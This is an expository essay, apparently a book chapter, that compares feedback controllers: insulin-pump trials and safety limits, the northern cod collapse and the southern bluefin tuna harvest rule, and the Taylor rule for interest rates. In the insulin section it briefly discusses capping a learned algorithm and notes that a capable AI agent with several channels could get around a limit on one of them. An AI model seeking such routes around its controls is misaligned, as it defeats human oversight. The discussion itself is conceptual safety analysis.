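Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested the commercial system Control-IQ for six months in 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven American centres. They randomly assigned 112 to the closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and a glucose sensor without the automation. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% of the day in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other. After adjustment the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day.

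The closed-loop group also spent about 13 minutes less per day with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL), and nobody in either group had a low severe enough to need someone else's help. The advantage was largest at about five in the morning, when the algorithm targets a lower glucose level and presumably almost nobody is eating.

The comparison slightly overstates the system's advantage, because the control group's pumps could not suspend insulin when low blood sugar was predicted, as some pumps could by then. Most participants were also used to pumps and sensors before the trial, so they may have been better than average at using the equipment.

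The bionic pancreas tested in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) needs only the user's body weight to start, and then it keeps adapting its doses to that person. Most closed-loop systems need several personal settings, such as the steady background flow of insulin and the effect of one unit. At meals, the user chooses between "usual for me", "more" and "less" instead of counting carbohydrates. The user can't change the dose.

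Russell and colleagues studied 326 people aged 6 to 79 for 13 weeks, assigning 219 to the device and 107 to standard care. Time in range rose from 51% to 65% with the device and from 51% to 54% without it, and the adjusted difference was again 11 points. This was a harder test than the earlier one because 30% of the comparison group already used another closed-loop system.

The results on low glucose are less clear. Time below 54 mg/dL was about the same in both groups. There were ten severe lows with the device and three with standard care, which is 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. Chance could easily explain a difference of this size, but there were too few events to rule out a real increase.

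### What people still do

Both devices depended on people. A person who announces a meal gives the algorithm information about it before blood glucose rises, much as the nerves in a cow's skin detect cold air before its blood cools. Clinicians choose targets and settings, and they teach people what to do when the equipment fails. Engineers do a great deal of work before anyone wears the device. For example, *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* describes tests of a dosing algorithm on simulated patients, with meals of three sizes and doses that were too small, about right or too large. Simulation allows engineers to study dangerously low blood glucose thousands of times without harming anyone.

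Researchers have begun to test how much of this help the controller needs. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which adults used an open-source system for 12 weeks and announced their meals. The researchers then randomly assigned 73 of them to continue or stop announcing meals for another 12 weeks. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

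So people removed one kind of intelligence from the loop and the result hardly changed. Lal and colleagues point out that users developed this way of dosing without artificial intelligence or machine learning. The algorithm responds to an unexpected rise in glucose with a series of small, quick doses. However, it has more adjustable settings than any other, and ideally someone who understands both diabetes and the algorithm should tune them. Some of the intelligence once needed at mealtimes is therefore now needed during set-up.

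Even a learned algorithm can't detect a meal from glucose readings alone until the meal has changed them. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that detect or compensate for unannounced meals. Some check whether glucose is rising faster than a threshold, and others use neural networks. The median sensitivity was 88%, so the algorithms missed about one meal in eight, and detection took 25 to 40 minutes. Much of this evidence comes from simulated patients. In a trial with real patients, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a neural network that took 25.9 minutes on average to detect a meal.

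According to Lal and colleagues, no commercial system was cleared to run without meal announcements at the start of 2026. DISN UK's *World’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* reports that the British company CamDiab now has approval for one. Others are still in development. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes promising early results from 24 adults who used a new MiniMed algorithm with and without announcements, but MiniMed (2026) still listed its fully closed-loop technology as investigational in November.

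Automation may help even more in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomized trials with 786 adults and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range. MedTech Dive reports that the pump maker Insulet wants to remove the clinician's settings as well as the mealtime doses, and has tested its system in a 24-person trial.

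### Known failures

Equipment caused most of the reported problems in both trials. The infusion set, the tubing and small cannula that carry insulin from the pump into the skin, can block or come loose. Glucose then rises and the algorithm calls for more insulin, but that insulin doesn't reach the body. The pump may also count the undelivered insulin as active. An infusion-set failure caused the one case of ketoacidosis in the trial by Brown and colleagues. Russell and colleagues recorded 214 episodes of high glucose with the bionic pancreas, nearly all caused by such failures, and two with standard care. The comparison is misleading because the protocol required reports of infusion-set failures only in the device group.

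Sensors fail too. A falsely high reading leads to unneeded insulin, and a missing reading leaves the algorithm with nothing to respond to. When the bionic pancreas loses its sensor, it keeps delivering background insulin at a rate based on earlier data. This is open-loop control, like the heating timer, and it works only while the person's needs stay roughly the same.

Exercise is difficult because it can begin after the insulin for a meal is already under the skin. Users can report it in advance, but Lal and colleagues note that people easily forget, particularly when they exercise less often than they eat. Slow insulin makes both problems worse because it takes effect late for a large meal and keeps working after glucose has stopped rising. Most pumps also cannot raise glucose. Some experimental systems add glucagon, a hormone that lets the controller raise glucose as well as lower it.

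In March 2019 Brown and colleagues suspended automatic dosing because of a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or trigger a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The 33 people affected ran their pumps by hand for up to four weeks until an update arrived, and no serious harm occurred. This fallback is possible only because users still know how to manage their own insulin.

### A fixed limit over a learned algorithm

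Neural networks have started to replace the dosing algorithm itself. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a pilot trial of one such network with 15 adults. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, reports that the network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established algorithm. The network needed one-sixth as much computation.

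*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* summarizes a study in which Pryor and colleagues tried a later network, only 11 kilobytes in size, on six adults for a week. The participants' glucose was in range 67.7% of the time without meal announcements. In a retrospective check, 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of those from the original algorithm, and it never deviated from that algorithm when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. These networks closely reproduce the performance of algorithms that engineers already understood, so they provide little evidence about a learned algorithm that finds its own strategies.

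An engineer can put a fixed limit on any such algorithm, whether or not anyone understands how it works inside. The learned part proposes a dose. A short rule then cuts the dose to whatever the limit on active insulin allows, or to zero if glucose is too low. For a given limit,

largest fall that insulin can cause = limit on active insulin × effect of one unit.

In the example above, the bound is 2.5 × 50 = 125 mg/dL at rest and 2.5 × 80 = 200 mg/dL during the run. It holds even if the algorithm proposes a hundred units, but it depends on someone having found out, at design time, how strongly one unit can act in that person.

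The arrangement closely resembles the milling company's cap on its buying agent, except that the limit applies to all the insulin still working, so splitting a dose does not get around it. The company could likewise stop the agent from getting around its cap by splitting orders if it capped the total amount of wheat the agent buys in a month.

Limits of this kind can leave some patients with too little insulin. Two children in the trial by Russell and colleagues had long periods of high glucose although the bionic pancreas was giving the maximum its algorithms allowed. Both were prescribed additional injections of long-acting insulin. Even when a limit suits nearly everyone, a person may therefore still need to be able to make exceptions. The trials tested each device as a whole, so they don't show how many episodes of low glucose the limits prevented.

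The limit is easier to apply to a pump than to most AI agents. The pump's algorithm can act on the body only through the dose, so limiting that one number limits everything it does. The algorithm also has no goal that the limit interferes with, so it has no reason to look for a way around it. If an agent can send messages, sign contracts and write software, limiting one of these leaves the others open.

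### The five questions

The controller measures glucose, which is nearly ideal because glucose outside the target range is either the harm itself or its direct cause. It doesn't measure whether insulin is reaching the body, nor does it measure ketones, the acids that build up when insulin isn't reaching it. Lal and colleagues suggest adding a continuous ketone sensor, though nobody has yet validated one for routine prevention of ketoacidosis.

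A glucose reading arrives every five minutes, but insulin takes hours to have its full effect, so the readings show the full result of a dose only hours later. This delay is usually tolerable when glucose is high, since most of the damage from high glucose builds up over years. Low glucose can become dangerous much faster, so many pumps suspend insulin when they predict low glucose.

Much of an automated insulin pump's model of the body is built at design time, through work such as equations, settings and simulated patients. Pumps with model-predictive control also forecast at run time, so they have the narrow competence described in the second conclusion of the earlier table. No pump has general intelligence, so the user and the clinician supply it when an illness, a blocked tube or an unplanned run takes the body outside what the algorithm can handle. The pump is therefore evidence about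 ordinary days more than about emergencies.

**Who adapts?** The body's need for insulin changes, but the body doesn't look for weaknesses in the algorithm. Users do change their behaviour. Lal and colleagues warn that automation may discourage exercise, because it is one of the few things users still have to adjust the system for. The bionic pancreas also adapts, to the user's benefit.

In both large trials, people with automated dosing spent more time in range than similar people treated over the same months, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the gain. Those with automated dosing were still out of range for about seven hours a day in the first trial and eight in the second. Trials of three to six months are too short to show how much eye and kidney damage the devices prevent.

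## Fishing quotas: the collapse of northern cod and rules tested in simulation

A fishing quota is the largest catch that a government or commission allows from one stock of fish, usually for a year. Like the limit on active insulin, it caps an amount and leaves all other choices to whatever it controls. But a quota controls fishing crews, who know the sea well, change their methods when the rules change and can often earn more by getting around the limit. They also work in an ecosystem that nobody can observe directly.

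Canada had quotas for northern cod when the stock collapsed in the early 1990s. An international commission adopted a formula for southern bluefin tuna quotas in 2011, and that stock has since grown from about 5% of its original size to about 28%.

### How Canada set the cod quota

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) quotes a former fisheries minister, John Crosbie, who wrote that cod was the reason people settled Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The fishery declined in the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s.

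The quota was roughly a target fishing rate multiplied by an estimate of the stock. Scientists express the rate as fishing mortality, F. If fishing were the only cause of death, a fraction e^(−F) of the fish would survive the year. Canada's target in the 1980s was an F of about 0.2, which removes a little under a fifth of the catchable fish a year.

The size of the stock was hard to estimate. Scientists recorded how many cod of each age the boats landed and worked backwards to the number that must have been alive in earlier years. This gives good figures for a generation that the boats have largely finished catching, but poor ones for the fish still in the sea, and the quota depends on those. So scientists also used trawl surveys by research vessels and the catch rates of commercial boats (the amount of fish caught for a given amount of fishing).

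### Why catch rates stayed high

Catch rates are a poor guide to the size of a stock because crews seek out the places where fish are concentrated. Suppose a million tonnes of cod occupy 100 squares of sea, with 10,000 tonnes in each. The stock then shrinks to 400,000 tonnes and retreats into 40 squares, still with 10,000 tonnes in each. Crews who know the grounds follow the cod and catch as much per hour as before.

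A scientist who assumes that the catch rate is proportional to the stock will still estimate a million tonnes. The quota stays at 200,000 tonnes, which is now half the stock. If the remaining cod do not multiply, there are 200,000 tonnes the next year, in 20 squares and at the same density, and the same quota takes all of them. In general,

real fishing rate = target rate × (estimated stock ÷ true stock).

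Fisheries scientists call this pattern hyperstability. The fleet's skill causes it, so the controller was relying on a measurement that the agents it controlled distorted just by fishing well.

Walters and Maguire (1996) argue in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* that optimistic assessments contributed to overfishing because they led to quotas that were too high, and because optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the industry to build too many boats. Actual fishing mortality in the 1980s was probably at least twice the target of 0.2. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined 20 cod stocks and found that fishing mortality was very high in the years before they collapsed and rose as the populations shrank, as in the example above.

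It is less certain how much of the error came from commercial catch rates. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, a later re-analysis, notes that nobody had checked all the supposed lessons of northern cod against the data. It tests several possible relationships between catch rate and stock size.

Cutting the quota was also politically difficult. Probe International, an advocacy group that blames political control of the fishery for the collapse, notes that 83% of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school, so many had no other trade. Ministers therefore had a reason to prefer the higher estimate when the evidence was unclear.

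### What the 1992 moratorium revealed

Canada closed the main fishery in 1992, though small inshore fisheries continued in most years. The spawning stock, the fish old enough to breed, kept falling until 1995, which suggests that fishing was not the only problem.

Scientists still disagree about why the cod collapsed. Hutchings and Myers (1994), in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?*, blamed overfishing. Government biologists had concluded that natural mortality (deaths from causes other than fishing) had increased. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, observed that this conclusion depended on treating the survey's errors for different ages of fish as independent. A survey that misses a large shoal undercounts several ages at once, so it is doubtful that the errors are independent.

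The government's current model supports a large role for natural mortality. Its estimated rate before the collapse is less than 0.4, which means at least two thirds of the older cod would survive a year without fishing. Its estimate for around 1992 to 1994 is 2.5, which means only 8% would. The period was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. However, a model can easily count fish that crews caught and threw overboard without reporting them as natural deaths, so the estimate doesn't settle the dispute.

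The closure of the northern cod fishery showed the limits of quotas as a controller, because a quota acts only on fishing. Fishing mortality has been below 0.05 since 2004, but natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995, and much of the stock's growth came only between 2010 and 2016.

### The disputed reopening

Canadian policy sorts fish stocks into three zones by comparing the spawning stock with the size that would support the largest sustainable catch. A stock below 40% of that size is in the critical zone, one between 40% and 80% is in the cautious zone, and one above 80% is in the healthy zone.

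The government reopened the commercial cod fishery in 2024, allowing total removals of 21,317 tonnes in the first season. The spawning stock had been stable since 2016, but a revised assessment had lowered the limit of the critical zone, which moved the stock out of it. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) objects that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted a few years earlier. Fisheries and Oceans Canada concedes that repeated downward revisions of the lines between zones have made the stock look better than the change in biomass alone would justify.

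The objection is strong against the 2024 decision but weaker against the stock's classification as healthy in 2026. The estimated spawning stock rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, or 2.3 times the limit. The 95% interval for the 2026 estimate is wide, from 423,000 to 696,000 tonnes. To stabilize the model, scientists also had to leave out all tagging data since 2020, which conflicted with the surveys and reported catches for reasons not yet known.

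The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). The government then raised the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, as ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium* reports. In the closest scenario in the official projections, with about 64,000 tonnes removed a year, the stock has a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance of being back in the critical zone.

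Canada has still not defined a maximum fishing rate for northern cod in each zone. Each new quota is therefore a fresh decision, open to the same pressures as in the 1980s.

### Choosing a rule by simulation

A management procedure settles that decision in advance. It specifies which data to collect, how to analyse them and a harvest control rule, which is a formula that turns the results into a quota. Scientists choose among candidate rules by management strategy evaluation, which tests each of them on simulated fisheries:

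1. Scientists build many versions of the fishery, called operating models. These differ wherever the evidence leaves room for doubt, for example about how well young fish survive or how much illegal fishing goes on.
2. Each version generates imitation survey data, with realistic errors.
3. The candidate rule receives only those data and calculates a quota.
4. A simulated fleet fishes, and the model works out how many fish are left.
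5. The cycle repeats over decades of simulated time, and the scientists compare how the stock and the catches did under each rule.

A successful rule has to produce acceptable results in most versions of the ecosystem, including pessimistic ones, but it doesn't have to predict the ecosystem. This is a much weaker requirement than the one assumed in the argument for an intelligent controller.

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members include Japan, Australia and Indonesia, turned to this method because its decision-making had broken down. Members disagreed about the state of the stock and how to assess it. With this method, they only had to agree on a set of models that covered the plausible range, not on a single one. The work lasted from 2002 to 2011, according to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, and produced the rule known as the Bali Procedure.

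The scientists tuned the Bali Procedure so that the stock reached 20% of its original spawning biomass by 2035 in 70% of the simulated futures. The rule relied partly on an aerial survey of young tuna. When that survey ended, the commission developed a new rule, the Cape Town Procedure, which it adopted in 2019 and has used for quotas since 2021. The target is now a 50% chance of reaching 30% of the original spawning biomass by 2035.

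### What the tuna rule measures and does

The Cape Town Procedure uses three measurements. The first is an estimate of the number of two-year-old tuna, from a method called gene-tagging. In the 2018 round, field workers took a small tissue sample from 6,295 young fish and released them. A year later, others sampled 11,980 three-year-olds from the catch, and 66 of these had DNA that matched a released fish. If the tagged fish had mixed evenly with the rest, then

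number of young fish = tagged × sampled ÷ matches = 6,295 × 11,980 ÷ 66 ≈ 1.14 million.

The second measurement, close-kin mark-recapture, uses DNA to find parent-offspring pairs and half-siblings among thousands of sampled tuna. The fewer adults in the sea, the more often two sampled fish are related. The third is the number of tuna that longline boats, mostly Japanese, catch per thousand hooks. Like the cod catch rates, it has the weakness of depending on how good crews are at finding fish, which affects the two genetic methods much less.

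The CCSBT specification combines the three in one line:

new quota = old quota × (1 + catch-rate term + close-kin term) × gene-tagging factor.

The catch-rate term is zero while the four-year average catch rate stays between two fixed bounds. Outside them, it is 0.9 times the proportional distance from the nearer bound, so a catch rate 20% above the upper bound contributes +0.18. The close-kin term is 1.25 times the amount by which the adult population's growth rate exceeds a small threshold, so growth of 4% a year contributes about +0.05. Both terms become much weaker once the stock reaches its target.

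The gene-tagging factor is 1 as long as the average number of young fish is between 1 million and 2.6 million. It falls faster below this range than it rises above it. At half the lower bound the factor is 0.5^1.5, or about 0.35, a cut of 65%, while at twice the upper bound it is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, a rise of only 19%.

Finally, the rule limits each change to between 100 and 3,000 tonnes, and the quota then applies for three years. With an old quota of 20,000 tonnes, the contributions above and a normal number of young fish, the formula gives 20,000 × 1.23 = 24,600 tonnes, which the 3,000-tonne limit reduces to 23,000.

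Much of the thinking behind this controller went into its design. Scientists spent nine years on the first rule and tested the second against a new set of operating models. Running the rule takes a short calculation, and the specification forbids "tinkering" with the answer. The rule is more complex than a thermostat because it fits a small population model to the kinship data each time. Geneticists also have to produce its inputs. But to set a new quota, nobody has to forecast its effect on the ocean, and members don't have to argue again about the state of the stock.

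The stock grew from about 5% of its original spawning biomass in 2010 to about 20% in 2020. Later CCSBT assessments use a slightly different measure, the total reproductive output of all age classes. They put the stock at 23% of the unfished level in 2023 and 28% in 2026, with an uncertainty range of 21% to 37%. The CCSBT now expects the stock to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. The annual quota rose from 17,647 tonnes in 2018 to 20,647 in 2024, and it will be 23,647 from 2027. Both increases are the full 3,000 tonnes that the rule allows.

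### When the sea leaves the simulated range

The formula can't detect when conditions at sea differ from those under which it was tested, so people have to check. Every year the commission's scientific committee compares new data with the range the operating models predicted. If a measurement falls outside the 95% interval, or if the fishery or the data collection has changed greatly, the committee can declare exceptional circumstances and advise a different quota.

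Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, ran such a check for Australia's national science agency. The catch rate for 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969 and lay at the edge of the simulated range. The Japanese fleet had been fishing in fewer and fewer areas, and the statistical model that turns its catches into an index had predicted high catch rates for the areas without boats. Crews may also have been keeping small fish that they used to release, because their quotas had grown. This index was the main reason for the recommended increase in quota from 2027.

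The case is uncomfortably similar to northern cod, except that measurements that don't depend on catch rates also suggested that the stock was growing. The kinship data were within the expected range, and the gene-tagging estimates showed a rising trend. Preece and colleagues advised keeping the increase and investigating the index. In 2026 the committee declared the high 2025 catch rate an exceptional circumstance but left its advice unchanged, because it judged the risk to the stock to be low.

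The gene-tagging may be a more serious problem. The commission cut its funding in 2024 and changed the programme in ways the simulations did not cover. Preece and colleagues conclude that if the changes continue, scientists should design and test a new rule. Without good data on young fish, the rule would depend more on the catch rate, the measurement they trust least.

The review would be harder if the stock crashed, because the formula can cut a quota of 23,647 tonnes by no more than 3,000 tonnes, or 13%, at a time. Halving the quota would take four three-year periods. That is fast enough in some of the bad futures in the operating models, but in a collapse as sudden as that of northern cod, the committee would have to step in and the member countries would have to accept a large cut. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young tuna, at the edge of the tested range. The committee waited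 for more data because the simulations suggested that the rule could cope with such low numbers. It left the quota alone in its other reviews too, so nobody knows how quickly it would act in an emergency.

### The five questions for cod and tuna

| | Northern cod before 1992 | Southern bluefin tuna since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the controller measure? | Ages of landed fish, research surveys and commercial catch rates | Longline catch rates and numbers of young fish; since 2021 also kinship among sampled fish |
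| How late is the feedback? | Several years, until most of a generation has passed through the nets | About two years for gene-tagging, and each quota then applies for three years |
| Where is the model? | In a new assessment for each quota | Mostly in simulations at design time |
| Who adapts? | Crews and, in its own way, the ecosystem | Crews, and the countries that fund the data |
| What happened? | Collapse, then decades of low stocks | Growth from about 5% to 28% of the original stock |

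The tuna rule has succeeded so far despite slow feedback, partly because the tuna stock itself changes slowly. The rule's population model counts tuna as adults from the age of six, so gene-tagging can reveal a weak generation some years before it reaches the breeding stock. Like the nerves in the cow's skin, gene-tagging lets the controller respond to a cause before the main effect arrives.

Canada used more judgment in setting its cod quotas than the tuna commission uses in setting its own. Canadian scientists reassessed the cod from the latest evidence, and ministers could take any fact into account. That flexibility didn't help when the main measurements were misleading, and it let optimism and political pressure influence decisions. A fixed rule using the same catch-rate data might have failed too, so the comparison is evidence for good measurements at least as much as for simple rules.

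Tuna fleets have tried to get around their limits. The CCSBT corrects its historical data for large unreported longline catches between 1989 and 2005. The correction uses market-based estimates, which put the real catch in 1994 at 2.66 times the reported catch. Underreporting also distorts the catch rates that scientists use to set the next quota. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it for control. According to the CCSBT, the designers responded by including plausible illegal catches in the operating models. Members must also deduct any excess catch from later quotas. Indonesia exceeded its limit by 457 tonnes over 2019 and 2020 and is deducting this from its quotas between 2022 and 2026 (CCSBT, 2025).

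Neither fishery had a control group, and other stocks complicate the comparison. Pacific bluefin tuna fell to 2.6% of its historic population and then recovered substantially under a rebuilding plan. The countries that fish it in the eastern Pacific did not adopt a long-term strategy with automatic cuts until September 2026, according to *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree* (De Augustinis, 2026). Strict limits can therefore rebuild a tuna stock without such a strategy. The same countries could not agree on a similar arrangement for three other tuna species, even though most of the scientific method already exists.

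A neighbouring cod stock off southern Newfoundland does have a management procedure, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that the stock has been in the critical zone since 2000. Southern bluefin tuna has not faced a rise in natural mortality comparable to the one the Canadian model estimates for northern cod. Its recovery is therefore good evidence that a short rule can restrain capable fleets, but weaker evidence that the rule would keep working during a sudden change in the ecosystem.

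## Steering inflation with an interest rate

Weaver asked how a currency can be "wisely and effectively stabilized", how far a country can safely rely on supply and demand, and how much economic control it needs to prevent wide swings between prosperity and depression.

Most countries now give much of this work to a central bank, which tries to keep inflation (the yearly rise in overall prices) low and steady. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. In the United States, the central bank is the Federal Reserve, or Fed, and a committee of officials sets the rate.

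A central bank steers a whole economy mainly by setting one interest rate. The people in that economy read the bank's announcements and plan around them.

### Facts that no single brain holds

Hayek gave his Nobel lecture in 1974, while inflation was accelerating, and he blamed it on economists' advice. Many of them believed that employment rises with total spending, so a government could secure full employment by keeping spending high enough. Hayek conceded that this theory had stronger statistical support than any other explanation of unemployment, but he thought it was false.

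Hayek thought unemployment arises mainly because workers and other resources are in the wrong places. For example, a country might have too many shipbuilders and too few nurses while its total spending looks about right. To measure the mismatch, an economist would need to know the wages and prices at which supply would equal demand in every market. These depend on what each buyer, seller and worker knows about their own circumstances. Hayek said such facts "cannot be known to the scientific observer, or to any other single brain".

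He thought economists had responded by treating whatever they could measure as important. They had figures for total spending but none for the mismatch, so they left the mismatch out.

Hayek thought that only pattern predictions were possible in such a system. These describe the general character of an outcome but not its details. For example, someone who knows the rules of various ball games can soon tell which one they are watching and what kinds of moves to expect, but predicting the result would require knowing the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment. Hayek counted pattern predictions as scientific because they can be proved false. He wanted policymakers to provide good conditions for growth, as a gardener does, rather than shape every detail like a craftsman.

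Weaver hoped that electronic computers and teams from many sciences would make problems of organized complexity manageable. Hayek agreed that computers could easily do the calculations, but he thought the real obstacle was collecting the facts, and that science could do little about it.

His argument applies to any single controller that needs those facts. A more intelligent controller would reason better from what it knew but would still lack most of the relevant knowledge. An AI could collect far more data than any official could in 1974, perhaps including nearly every card payment. But payments don't show what people would have bought at other prices, or what a shopkeeper will do if a rival closes.

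Hayek's own explanation of unemployment is hard to check because, as he admitted, nobody could test it statistically. His general argument is more convincing, and it allows for a controller that relies only on a pattern, such as inflation tending to fall after interest rates rise. His warning about measurable quantities applies to that controller too, since inflation may be steady while something nobody measures goes wrong.

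### How people break a fixed relation

Even a pattern that has held for decades can disappear when a government tries to use it. Suppose that everyone has expected 2% inflation for twenty years, and that economists find this relation in the records:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2).

The government accepts 6% inflation to bring unemployment down from 5% to 3%. This works at first, because workers agreed to their wages when they expected 2% inflation. Their labour is now cheap relative to the prices firms charge, so firms hire more workers. In the next round of wage talks, workers expect 6% inflation and ask for higher pay. The 2 in the formula was the inflation rate people expected, and it is now 6. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation stays at 6%.

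To hold unemployment at 3%, the government would have to keep inflation four points above whatever people expected. If people always expected last year's rate, inflation would have to go from 6% to 10% and then 14%. Hayek similarly warned that some jobs created by extra spending might last only as long as inflation kept accelerating.

The economist Robert Lucas generalized the problem in 1976. The Lucas critique holds that a relation estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. His examples were consumption, investment and price setting. One response, described in Taylor's *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993), is to build people's expectations into the model so that simulated households and firms adjust to each policy under test.

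Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had made a related observation in 1975. In its original form, Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. Lucas was concerned with predicting the effects of a new policy, and Goodhart with the quantity a controller steers by.

Money-supply targets became the standard example. They rely on the relation

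inflation ≈ growth of money + growth of velocity − growth of output,

where velocity is the number of times a unit of money pays for new output in a year. Taylor works through the Fed's target for 1992, which was money growth of 2.5% to 6.5%. If velocity is steady and output grows by 2.5%, the target implies inflation of 0% to 4%. But if people decide to keep more money in the bank and velocity falls by 5% that year, the same money growth implies that prices fall by 1% to 5%.

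In the 1970s Britain penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks responded by arranging credit in forms that the official measure of money excluded. When the government removed the penalties in 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and measured money jumped. Its growth far exceeded the government's new target, yet inflation fell steeply over the next few years.

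From 1981, banks throughout the United States could pay interest on chequing accounts. People moved savings into these accounts, so the narrow measure of money grew quickly while its velocity fell. Both countries stopped relying on monetary targets during the 1980s, although Taylor notes that the velocity of some measures of money remained stable over the long run.

The British episode is a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the banks were avoiding the control itself. The American one is less clear, since the new accounts and falling inflation would have changed people's behaviour even if the Fed had ignored the money supply.

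A fixed target for money growth also has the heating timer's weakness, because it stays the same even if velocity changes and inflation rises.

### The Taylor rule

Taylor's 1993 paper proposed a rule that responds to inflation directly. Clarida (2022) credits the paper with filling a vacuum and with an enormous influence on what central banks do. The rule is

i = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2,

where i is the interest rate, p is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above its trend. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above trend, then

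i = 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5.

If inflation is 2% and output is on trend, the rate is 4%.

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. This matters because spending depends largely on the real interest rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus inflation. When inflation goes from 2% to 4% with output on trend, the rule raises the rate from 4% to 7%, and the real rate rises from 2% to 3%. If the bank added only half a point for each point of inflation, it would set the rate at 5%. The real rate would then fall to 1%, making borrowing cheaper when the bank wanted people to borrow less.

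Taylor drew on a comparison of nine economic models that each covered several countries. The best coefficients differed from model to model, but rules that responded to prices and output generally kept the economy steadier than rules that responded to the money supply or the exchange rate.

His own simulations tested fixed exchange rates, under which all the large economies have to share one interest rate. Fluctuations in output were nearly twice as large in Germany and Japan as when each country set its own rate. A shared rate is like the thermostat that controls two separate rooms, because a rate that suits the average may suit neither country.

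Taylor chose round coefficients to make the rule easy to discuss, and was surprised by how closely it matched the Fed's actual decisions from 1987 to 1992. The main exception was after the stock market crash of October 1987, when the Fed cut rates to keep money flowing through the financial system. Taylor thought the cut was right, and wrote that operating a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer".

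The oil shock of 1990 shows what he meant by judgement. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel at the end of July to a peak of $46 in October. US government economists estimated that a temporary 50% rise in oil prices could raise the general price level by about 1% and, after a longer delay, lower output by about as much. Under the formula, an extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the interest rate, and a one-point fall in output subtracts 0.5. The formula would therefore have raised the rate as the economy weakened.

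Taylor thought this would be a mistake if prices soon fell back. The futures market suggested they would, because the price for delivery at the end of 1991 had risen by only about $4 while the current price had risen by $25. Averaging inflation over a longer period could have built some of this caution into the formula, but would also have made the rule more complicated.

### Testing the rules in rival models

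Nobody knows which model of the economy is right, so economists test rules much as the tuna scientists did. They take a rule that works well in one simulated economy and try it in others.

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) compares simple and complicated interest-rate rules in four models of the American economy. For each model, the researchers looked for the rules that kept inflation and output steadiest without making interest rates swing too much. The complicated rules, which responded to more variables or to more past values of inflation and output, hardly improved on the best simple rules in the model they were tuned for. They typically did poorly in the other three, because their extra terms fitted details of one model that the others did not share.

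The simple rule that did so well was not Taylor's. It was a first-difference rule, in which inflation and the output gap determine the change in the interest rate instead of its level:

new rate = previous rate + a × (inflation − target) + b × output gap,

where a and b are fixed numbers. Errors accumulate in the rate, as in the integral term of a PID controller. In all four models, the best first-difference rules did much better than rules of Taylor's type.

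All four models assumed rational expectations, meaning that people forecast the future as well as the model allows. The economist Thomas Sargent suspected that the reassuring result mainly reflected this shared assumption. *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) therefore compared three models that differed more. In one, people look only ahead, in another they look only at the past, and the third is a mixture. It scored each rule by how much inflation, the output gap and the interest rate varied under it.

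First-difference rules can fail badly when people base their expectations only on the past. A change in the interest rate then has its largest effect several years later, so a central bank that keeps raising the rate until inflation returns to target will raise it much too far. This is a more severe form of the thermostat's delay problem. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland found in *Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion* that a first-difference rule made the variability of inflation and output infinite in backward-looking models, though it did very well in forward-looking ones.

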